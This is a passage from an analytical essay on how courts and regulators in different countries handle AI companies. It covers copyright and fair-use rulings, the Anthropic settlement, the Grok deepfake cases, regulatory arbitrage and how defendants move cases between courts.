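Szpunar did want the Court to rule on what happens when a chatbot looks up news articles to answer a question. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Google could infringe publishers' rights by getting round a paywall, or by giving answers that follow an article's wording so closely that people can skip the article. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presents the opinion as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. A company could probably do that with filters and shorter summaries, without retraining the model.

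Like Company was not an ideal claimant for such an important case. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the Hungarian reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious. Better-prepared publishers could not stop Like Company from reaching the Court first. Even if publishers win, they might not get much money. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that would lose too much by disappearing from Google's services may have to accept whatever Google offers.

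### Three American rulings on fair use

American law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it gives the material a new purpose.

| Case | Material | Result | What mattered most |
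|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, trial court, June 2025 | Books, some bought and some pirated | Training was fair; keeping a pirated library was not | Training was highly transformative |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, trial court, June 2025 | Pirated books | Training was fair | The authors had little evidence of market harm |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, appeals court, September 2026 | Summaries of legal points | Training was not fair | ROSS was building a direct competitor |

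Two judges in the same federal district in California decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey* two days apart, and both ruled that the training was fair use. But they disagreed about the harm that AI-written books might do to authors. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write. He reasoned that the children may one day compete with the authors they learned from, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that competition. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person can use a model to produce competing books in enormous numbers. He thought this "market dilution" would often make training illegal, but the 13 authors suing Meta had hardly argued the point. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each decision depended on the evidence in that case. Chhabria's opinion suggested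 what evidence the next group of authors should bring.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers. The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train the engine. They used thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the legal database Westlaw add to court rulings. The engine returned passages from the rulings and wrote nothing new. ROSS advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that ROSS's copying was not fair use. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI.

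OpenAI can therefore argue that the ruling has little to do with ChatGPT, which writes new text and competes less directly with most of what it learned from. News publishers can reply that a chatbot summarising the news does compete with them. Copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. ROSS reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026). The justices often wait for appeals courts to disagree before taking a case, and so far only the Third Circuit has ruled on fair use in AI training.

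Judges also disagree about whether to count lost licence fees as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the fees authors might have charged for training. Chhabria called the argument circular, since an owner can demand a fee only if the use isn't fair. The trial judge in *ROSS* did count a potential market for training data. A group of rights holders, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, told the appeals court that such a market already exists. If judges accept this, every licence a developer buys becomes evidence against its fair use defence.

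The next important ruling should come from New York, where one judge, Sidney Stein, is handling about a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

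Anthropic won the larger argument in *Bartz* but still agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion two and a half months later. Judge Alsup had ruled that the company could train on books and could buy and scan printed ones. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library, and he ordered a trial over those copies. In July 2025 he let the copyright owners of the pirated books sue as a class.

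American law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving any loss, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. The settlement eventually covered about 482,000 works, so the range was

482,000 × $750 ≈ $362 million
482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

The settlement came to about $3,100 a work. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of losing the trial, settling was cheaper as long as it expected a jury to award more than about $3,900 a work. An award at the upper end of the range could have ruined the company, while the settlement cost less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued it.

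The size of the class and the fixed minimum award mattered more here than the novelty of the legal question. Families suing over chatbot deaths have neither a large class nor a fixed minimum award, but state attorneys general are in a position more like the authors' because they can claim a penalty for each violation.

Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files and any copies. It did not have to delete or retrain a model, and it got no licence for future training. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct and kept any claims about what Claude writes. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

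Anthropic began the main change in how it got its books before authors sued it in August 2024. That February, it had hired a former Google executive to obtain books, and it was soon buying them in bulk, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, since authors were already suing OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had deleted two sets of pirated books in 2022, before any author sued it, and the authors now suing it have sought its internal messages about why.

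Alsup's ruling and the settlement give other developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on. They also led plaintiffs to focus on piracy claims. Two authors sued Apple over pirated books on the day the *Bartz* settlement became public, and others sued Salesforce the next month. But a developer that switches from pirated books to bought ones can train the same model on the same text. The author receives at most the royalty on one copy, and nothing if the copy is second-hand.

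### When one ruling binds the next case

A ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries. An American judge may find the Munich court's account of memorisation persuasive, but still has to apply the American statute. Within the United States, *ROSS* binds federal trial judges in Delaware but not in New York or California. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges even in the same court, so Chhabria could disagree with Alsup two days later.

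Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore*, an American judge can also stop a company from rearguing a lost point against new plaintiffs. In that case, a federal regulator had proved that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court let shareholders use the finding in their own suit. The point must be the same in both cases, the first judgment must have depended on it, and the company must have had a full chance to contest it.

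A company can't use its wins against new plaintiffs in the same way. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast had sued the US government for technical documents about a vintage plane and lost. When his friend sued for the same documents, the Supreme Court held that the earlier loss did not bind the friend. Meta's win in *Kadrey* likewise binds only the 13 authors who sued. A certified class action is the main exception, because its result binds every member who doesn't opt out. This makes a class action riskier for plaintiffs and a class settlement more valuable to a company.

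Suppose a company faces five similar trials, with a 20% chance of losing each, and the results are independent. On average it will lose one. If its first loss also decided every later case, the average number of losses would be

0.20 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.59 + 0.67 ≈ 2.3

Each term is the chance that the company has lost at least once by that trial. This gives the company good reason to settle, before judgment, the case it is most likely to lose, because a settlement normally doesn't decide any issue that later plaintiffs can use.

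In practice the effect is smaller, because a trial judge may refuse to apply *Parklane* if the new plaintiff could easily have joined the first case, if the company had little reason to fight that case hard, or if earlier rulings conflict. The Supreme Court gave the example of a railway that wins 25 suits over one crash and then loses the 26th, where the remaining passengers should not win automatically. A developer that has won some cases can therefore use those wins to argue that a loss should not decide the remaining suits.

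States also set their own rules on who can rely on their courts' findings in later cases. Florida generally limits this to the parties to the first case, so even if Florida proves that OpenAI misled the public, families elsewhere may have to prove it again. They can still use any evidence that becomes public.

Conflicts between courts tend to shrink over time. Appeals courts reverse some decisions, and the US Supreme Court can impose one answer nationally. Legislatures can change the statute, as Japan's did in 2018 when it broadly allowed copying for data analysis. Settlements end individual disputes but may keep the legal question open for longer. Anthropic's settlement, for example, ended any chance that an appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training.

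### Who gains from the uncertainty?

If inconsistent rulings push companies towards licences, we would expect developers to buy more of them while the law is unclear. The deals on record fit this idea but don't prove it.

| Period | Examples of licences |
|---|---|
| Before the June 2025 rulings | OpenAI with the Associated Press (July 2023), Axel Springer (December 2023), News Corp (May 2024) and the Washington Post (April 2025); Amazon with the New York Times (May 2025) |
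| After them | Universal Music with Udio (October 2025); Warner Music with Udio and Suno (November 2025); Meta with CNN, USA Today and other news outlets (December 2025) |

OpenAI signed its first news deals before any court had ruled on training a generative model, and its Associated Press deal came five months before the New York Times sued. Other developers kept signing deals after two judges had ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta. Legal risk can't fully explain these deals, because developers also get things that fair use doesn't provide, such as archive access and permission to show current articles in answers. Meta's news deals were mainly for current articles. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of each price was for legal protection.

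The music deals are better evidence that a lawsuit can change training. In 2024, record companies sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs. Suno settled with Warner before any court had ruled on its fair-use defence, and said it would introduce models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing ones. That is a bigger change than Anthropic made, but Suno is much smaller than a frontier developer and depends on one kind of content, which three large companies mostly control. An author has far less power over a developer that trains on millions of books.

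When courts disagree, plaintiffs benefit if a single win exposes the company to large damages or stops it from selling something valuable. GEMA's win did neither, and Klos (2025) expected the cost to OpenAI to be manageable, though he called the ruling a significant setback for the industry. A plaintiff's loss may also set a precedent that hurts others, as Getty's did for anyone in Britain who wants to argue that a model is an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its training claim, so the judge never ruled on it, which limited the damage.

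When courts disagree, developers gain time, because they can keep training and selling models during appeals unless a court orders them to stop. They can also cite the conflicting rulings when they ask for a single national rule, which they would like to be lenient and to preempt state law. Even before any court had ruled on generative AI, OpenAI was asking the US government in March 2025 to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted material. Esfandiari (2026) reports in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* that in October 2026 the company published excerpts from 20 briefs urging the New York court to find that training is fair use.

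Uncertainty also costs developers money, but the largest can afford it. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and keep operating. ROSS had closed by early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. It was still fighting the case more than five years later.

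## Do AI companies change a product everywhere, or only where they lost?

When courts disagree, a global company that loses in a strict jurisdiction can comply worldwide, make a local version of the product, withdraw from that jurisdiction, or ignore the ruling. Someone who sues in Amsterdam to protect people in Chicago needs the company to comply worldwide, and it will usually do so only if the other options cost more.

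### What each option costs

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $20 billion a year. A court orders it to use a stricter design in a jurisdiction that supplies 5% of that revenue, or $1 billion. The design puts off some customers, so the developer loses 1% of its revenue in any jurisdiction where it uses the design. The developer makes $300 million a year in profit in the court's jurisdiction, which it would lose by withdrawing.

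| Option | First-year cost if a local version costs $50m to make | First-year cost if it means training a second model for $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | $200m | $200m |
| Make a local version | $10m + $50m = $60m | $10m + $500m = $510m |
| Withdraw | $300m | $300m |
| Ignore the ruling | Whatever penalties the court can collect | Whatever penalties the court can collect |

If the court can collect large penalties, the developer makes a separate version for that jurisdiction when doing so costs $50 million, and complies everywhere when it costs $500 million. If the developer earned only $100 million in profit there, it would rather withdraw from the jurisdiction than comply everywhere.

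A local version is the cheaper way to comply whenever

extra cost of a local version < 1% × revenue from everywhere else

The right-hand side here is $190 million, and it shrinks as more courts demand the same design. If jurisdictions that account for 80% of revenue required it, only $4 billion would come from elsewhere, and a laxer version for those customers would be worth at most $40 million. The developer would then give everyone the strict design, even if a second version cost only $50 million.

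Courts that demand different designs can also lead a company to change its product worldwide, even when no single jurisdiction is large enough to cause that change alone. Four local versions at $60 million each would cost $240 million, so one worldwide design that satisfied all four courts would be cheaper, if such a design exists.

The comparison also depends on how long the product lasts. Over three years, complying worldwide would cost $600 million and a second model would cost $530 million, so the developer would split the product. But frontier developers replace their models more often than that, and they would have to pay for a second version of each one.

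Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without any treaty. Bradford argues that companies follow a strict rule everywhere if the market is large, its regulators can enforce the rule, the rule covers something that can't easily move away (such as consumers), and separate versions cost more than they save. A large market is expensive to leave, and enforcement makes the rule risky to ignore. Bradford calls the last condition "non-divisibility", and it corresponds to the $500 million case in the table.

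A regulation binds every company in the market, while a court ruling usually binds only the defendant. Like Meta, a developer may fear being the only company bound, which gives it another reason to make a local version of its product.

### Settings and training data

In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making several changes.

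Those changes reached different groups of people. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. People throughout Europe got a form to object to the use of their data in training. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI announced a setting that let users worldwide keep their conversations out of training. Business customers also wanted more control over their data, so the Italian order may only have sped up that setting.

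Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in August 2024 because the social media platform X was using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot. X said it might be unable to serve its European users if the regulator won, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*. X then agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Data Protection Commission (2024) ended the case in September, when X made that promise permanent. The promise covered only users in the EU and three neighbouring countries, and only the posts processed in those three months. In April 2025 the regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training.

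Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts in July 2024, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Meta also suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out data from under-18s. These changes applied only in Brazil. Two months of fines would have cost Meta only about half a million dollars, so it was probably more worried about heavier penalties or its relations with the regulator.

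In Europe, Meta paused similar training in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The training began in May 2025, using adults' public posts unless they objected. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, but lost a few days before it started. Meta did not give its American users the same right to object.

These results fit the cost model fairly well. A company knows roughly where each account holder lives, so it can cheaply leave out one region's posts. It would lose a lot of training material if it left out everyone's. The model also helps explain two of the American changes. OpenAI launched parental controls worldwide, probably because they cost it little revenue anywhere. Meta's time limits for teenagers cost it advertising revenue, and it agreed to them only for the states and territories that signed.

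### Grok and the people in the pictures

The strongest evidence that AI companies change products beyond the places where they lost comes from Grok's image editor. In late December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that over the next 11 days Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

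Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia moved to ban Grok (Ang 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. X announced two restrictions on 14 January. According to the German broadcaster DW, one stopped all users from having the Grok account edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and the other stopped users from generating new pictures of that kind, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

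The morning after the announcement of the local restriction, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). Lawyers for X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, later said that by 20 January the safeguards on pictures of real people applied worldwide. If so, the companies dropped the local restriction within a week.

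No court had ruled against X or xAI over the pictures by then, so a judgment can't explain the worldwide change. Bans, investigations and bad publicity came in the same fortnight, and their effects are hard to separate. The bans were short. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs on 23 January, according to Dataconomy. Indonesia restored access to Grok about a week later, after X promised in writing to improve the service and obey the law (Republic World's *Indonesia Lets Elon Musk's Grok Back Online Under Tight Supervision* (2026)).

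A Dutch lawsuit then tested whether the safeguards worked. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in Amsterdam in February. On 9 March the defendants' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make intimate pictures of real people without consent. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

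The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) of 26 March found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked. It banned xAI from using Grok to undress Dutch residents in images without their consent, wherever the user is, and from making or distributing child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands. X's American company may not offer Grok on X while xAI breaks the ban on undressing Dutch residents. The judge reasoned that such an image harms its victim in the Netherlands even if X distributes it abroad. A sexualised image of an invented child has no Dutch victim, so the court had no power over what the American company did with those images abroad.

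Offlimits (2026) says that the ruling applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. This overstates the order, which legally protects only Dutch residents, but the group has a good practical argument. Blocking users in the Netherlands would not stop a user in Texas from uploading a photograph of a woman in Utrecht. xAI would have to learn where she lives, get her consent, or switch the function off for everybody, which is probably the simplest reliable choice.

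A British order might have a narrower effect than the Dutch one. Ofcom (2026) said that X could protect people in Britain without changing what users elsewhere see. British online safety law mainly protects people who use a service in Britain, and a company can usually identify them by their location, whereas the Dutch order protects the people in the pictures, who may never have used Grok.

The Dutch penalties are small. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. A company could afford to ignore the order, although a judge in a later case could set a higher penalty.

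It is unclear how fully xAI complied. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. That suggests poor moderation, but old images remaining online doesn't prove that Grok was still making new ones.

Still, the Dutch lawsuit produced an order faster than the regulators did. Offlimits got its ruling five weeks after applying to the court. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January, and it was still undecided on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Ofcom's case was still open in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Lawmakers took about as long as the regulators. *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes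 without consent* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the morning of the Dutch ruling, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI tools that undress people. The ban took effect in early December.

### Products that arrive late in Europe

Companies can also keep a new product out of a strict market until they are ready to meet its rules, and they have often done so in the EU.

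| Product | First release | EU release | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with regulators |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Complex European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules |

These delays harmed the companies less than withdrawing an existing product would have, because Europeans were not yet paying for the delayed products or relying on them. The delays also gave regulators some influence. Google postponed Bard's EU launch after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy, and Google added privacy controls before launching there.

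The companies' explanations call for some caution because all three were lobbying against the rules they blamed. New products often reach the United States first for ordinary reasons such as language and staffing. The delays also followed regulation more than lawsuits. But a developer that expects European courts to be strict about a new product can also delay its release there without first losing a case.

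Meta went further with some of its downloadable Llama models. In 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU the ones that handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its licence for those models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though it let them use products that others had built with the models. The licence could not physically stop anyone in Europe from obtaining a copy.

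### Moving away

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity or withholding a product to come under a more lenient legal system. Shell may look like an example. In November 2021, six months after a Dutch court ordered it to cut its emissions, the company announced it would move its headquarters and tax residence from The Hague to London.

Shell gave other reasons for moving its headquarters. It said it wanted to replace its two classes of shares with one, buy back shares more quickly and simplify its tax position. This is plausible, because the two classes dated from 2005 and only one was subject to Dutch tax on dividends. Shell also said, correctly, that the move would not affect the climate case. The Dutch courts kept the case, and Shell won its appeal three years later on grounds unrelated to the move. The move may help Shell more in Milieudefensie's second suit, where the court must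 first decide whether it has jurisdiction. A company that moves its headquarters can therefore make later lawsuits harder to bring, but it will rarely escape one that has already started.

OpenAI had more success against the Italian regulator, the Garante, without moving its headquarters. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's use of personal data and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the relevant period.

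A Rome court annulled both penalties on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European office when ChatGPT launched, so any EU country's regulator could act. But in February 2024, before the Garante made its final decision, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish company as its European base. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

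OpenAI had set up the Irish company in March 2023, six days before the Garante first acted. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and most large American technology companies base their European operations in Dublin, but the move had a considerable effect. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe on generative AI. The 2023 emergency order changed ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took another year and a half and came to nothing.

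The one-stop-shop rule limits regulators, but it doesn't stop people from suing in their own country. X's European company is also in Dublin, and in February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its own inquiry into Grok's pictures, but the Amsterdam judge could still hear Offlimits' claim. For campaigners outside Ireland, this is a strong reason to go to court rather than rely only on complaints to a regulator.

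A developer can move its training to another country more easily than it can move its customers. As Getty's dropped claim showed, British copyright law doesn't cover training done abroad, so a developer could train a model in Japan, where the law is more lenient, and sell it in Britain. To prevent this, the EU's AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. The preamble isn't binding on its own, so a court may still have to decide whether the duty covers training outside the EU.

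AI companies have threatened to leave jurisdictions much more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. After the state allowed the restructuring, Altman said he had told its attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

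Leaving California would protect OpenAI only partly. Foreigners and Americans from other states could no longer sue it in California simply because it was based there, and if it moved to Texas, they would face that state's cap on punitive damages. Californians could still sue in California over a product they used there. So could many people harmed by decisions the company made in San Francisco before it moved. OpenAI would also have to persuade its researchers to move, or leave them in California and keep making many of its decisions there.

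### Refusing to pay

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police a tool for identifying people. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. The French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview disobeyed its order. The fines total about €96 million.

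Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying that Clearview had ignored the European authorities. Managers who travel to Europe may take a criminal case more seriously than a fine. The Dutch regulator has also considered holding the company's directors personally responsible.

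Clearview was much more cooperative in Illinois, where a state law lets people sue over the use of their faces. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling most private businesses access to its database anywhere in the United States, and to deny Illinois police access for five years. In 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave members of a class action a 23% stake in the company. The Illinois law had more effect on Clearview than the regulators of four European countries because American courts could reach the company's assets and customers.

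Frontier developers can't easily copy Clearview, because they have paying customers and subsidiaries in Europe. Regulators can also put pressure on the businesses a company relies on. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to stop working with a platform, or internet providers to block it.

Chinese developers are often harder to reach because many have no office or significant assets in the countries where people use their models. When the Garante asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them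 in April after changing its privacy terms. Even a company with no assets in a country may comply if it wants customers there.

DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download and run, and an order against the developer has little effect on those copies. Removing a model from one website doesn't delete it from the computers of people who already have it, and they can alter it, including by removing its safeguards. An injured person may have a better chance against the business that offered them the model as part of a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach, since it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity but covers a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product. Liability might make the business more careful, but it gives the original developer much less reason to change.

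### What can a company divide by territory?

| Conduct | Can a company limit a change to one territory? |
|---|---|
| Age checks, default settings and time limits | Yes, by the user's location |
| Launch date | Yes |
| Use of customers' posts in training | Yes, by where the account holder lives |
| Filters on what a chatbot shows | Mostly, though users can disguise their location |
| Sexualised pictures of real people | Hardly, because the victim and the user may live in different countries |
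| What a model learns in training | Only by training or adapting a separate model |
| Publishing a model for download | No, because anyone can pass on a copy |

The answer could change if technology makes it cheaper to adapt a model for one country. Companies can already change some of a chatbot's behaviour by giving it different instructions in each country, without retraining it. Removing one author's books from a finished model is much harder.

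Safety testing before a release is unusual because the developer does it once for all markets but can launch in each on a different date. Suppose a Dutch court ordered three more months of tests on a new model. The developer could obey by launching three months late in the Netherlands and on time everywhere else. If the extra tests found a fault, the developer would probably fix it for all users to avoid maintaining two models. By then, people outside the Netherlands would have been using the faulty version for up to three months.

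## How do defendants fight back?

A company usually tries to avoid changing its product at all before it decides whether to change it everywhere or only where it lost. The tobacco companies avoided changes for four decades by refusing to settle. Today's defendants also try to move cases to courts they prefer, argue that the law protects them, lobby for new laws and put pressure on their opponents.

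### Changing the court

A defendant sued in a US state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, which is called removal. Companies often prefer federal court because the jurors come from a wider area and judges can combine the case with similar ones from other states. A company can remove a case only if a federal court could have heard it from the start. Usually that means the claim depends on federal law, or the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A company sued in its home state can't remove a case just because the two sides come from different states, so families who sue OpenAI in San Francisco's state court can normally stay there. A company also can't use that ground when a state government sues it, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

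In April 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in state court. They accused the oil companies of hiding the dangers of fossil fuels, and asked them to pay part of the cost of coping with heatwaves, wildfires, droughts and floods. The companies moved the case to federal court. A federal judge sent it back in September 2019, but the companies appealed. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026) describes how the dispute over which court should hear the case went to a federal appeals court, up to the US Supreme Court, and then through both again. It ended in April 2023, five years after the suit was filed, when the justices declined to hear the companies' second appeal.

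No judge paused the state case during those appeals, but the Colorado trial court took until June 2024 to rule on whether Boulder's main claims could proceed. In May 2025 the state's Supreme Court held, 5–2, that federal law did not block the claims. Discovery had still not begun when Exxon and Suncor then asked the US Supreme Court to end the case.

Delay saves money even for a company that eventually loses. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money, a $1 billion award that it pays six years late costs it, in today's money,

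$1,000m ÷ 1.08⁶ ≈ $630m

unless the court adds interest. Legal fees eat into that saving. For an AI developer, a delay of six years would also outlast several generations of models.

### Boulder at the Supreme Court

The justices considered the companies' request at five private conferences, according to SCOTUSblog's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, and agreed in February 2026 to hear the case. The main question is whether federal law preempts Boulder's claims. The companies argue that the Constitution's structure allows only federal law to govern pollution that crosses state borders, and that the Clean Air Act also blocks the claims. They warned that a win for Boulder would let juries make energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. The Trump administration supports them.

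Boulder replies that it is suing over deception and is not trying to regulate emissions. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, thinks Boulder has the better argument. He points out on Legal Planet, a law blog, that the Clean Air Act doesn't ban damages suits and has clauses that preserve state law. He also cites *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though federal regulators controlled nuclear safety.

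Eight justices heard the case on 5 October 2026, without Samuel Alito, who owns shares in an oil company. Elena Kagan asked the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, what text or precedent supported his constitutional theory, as Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. Kagan also compared the suit to the states' tobacco cases. Chief Justice John Roberts wasn't sure what made the suit different from others the Court had left to state courts, according to Sanders (2026) in *The Supreme Court justices weren't buying some of Big Oil's arguments*, published by an outlet with links to a campaign group. Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting the states' role in cross-border pollution.

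The justices had also told both sides to address whether the Court could decide the case yet. It can normally review a state court's ruling only once that ruling is final, and Boulder's case has not reached trial. The Court also requires a real injury, and Shanmugam conceded that the companies' only harm so far was their continuing legal fees. Ketanji Brown Jackson and Clarence Thomas, who rarely agree in major cases, both raised the issue of jurisdiction.

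Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, found the outcome hard to predict. The companies' broadest theory did badly, but some justices also doubted that such suits can succeed, as Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* notes. The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December 2026, and Mondaq expects a decision by mid-2027.

Camacho lists most of the outcomes below. The last column is an inference, since the case does not concern AI.

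| Ruling | Boulder's case | State-law suits against AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The Court lacks jurisdiction | Continues in Colorado | Continue; developers may have to wait for a final judgment before asking the Court to step in |
| 4–4 tie | Continues in Colorado | Continue, with no national precedent |
| Boulder wins | Goes to discovery | Continue; developers would have more need of a new federal statute |
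| The Court decides only the Clean Air Act question | Depends on the answer | Little direct effect, because the Act doesn't cover AI |
| Companies win narrowly: Colorado can't apply its law to emissions elsewhere | Claims about deception in Colorado survive | Deception claims mostly survive; claims about decisions made in another state are at risk |
| Companies win broadly | Ends, along with dozens of similar cases | Developers could argue that state law can't reach harms spread across many states |

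Even a broad ruling would not apply well to most claims by injured users, because a court can connect a conversation to a person in a particular state. State suits over how a developer trains and releases models would be more vulnerable to such a ruling. OpenAI makes most of those decisions in California, so it could argue that another state was trying to regulate conduct outside its borders. Plaintiffs might avoid the problem by relying on California law. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court let people harmed by water pollution from another state sue under the law of the state where the pollution began.

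### How AI companies have tried to move cases

OpenAI has gained much less time by moving a case to federal court than the oil companies did. After Florida sued it in June 2026, the company removed the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law. Florida had cited the federal children's privacy statute in a claim under its own consumer protection law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state called the removal "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). By 10 September the judge had sent the case back to state court, holding that the reference to a federal statute did not give her jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

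The detour took about three months. Later in September, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Few plaintiffs have asked a court to interfere so directly with how a frontier developer builds its models.

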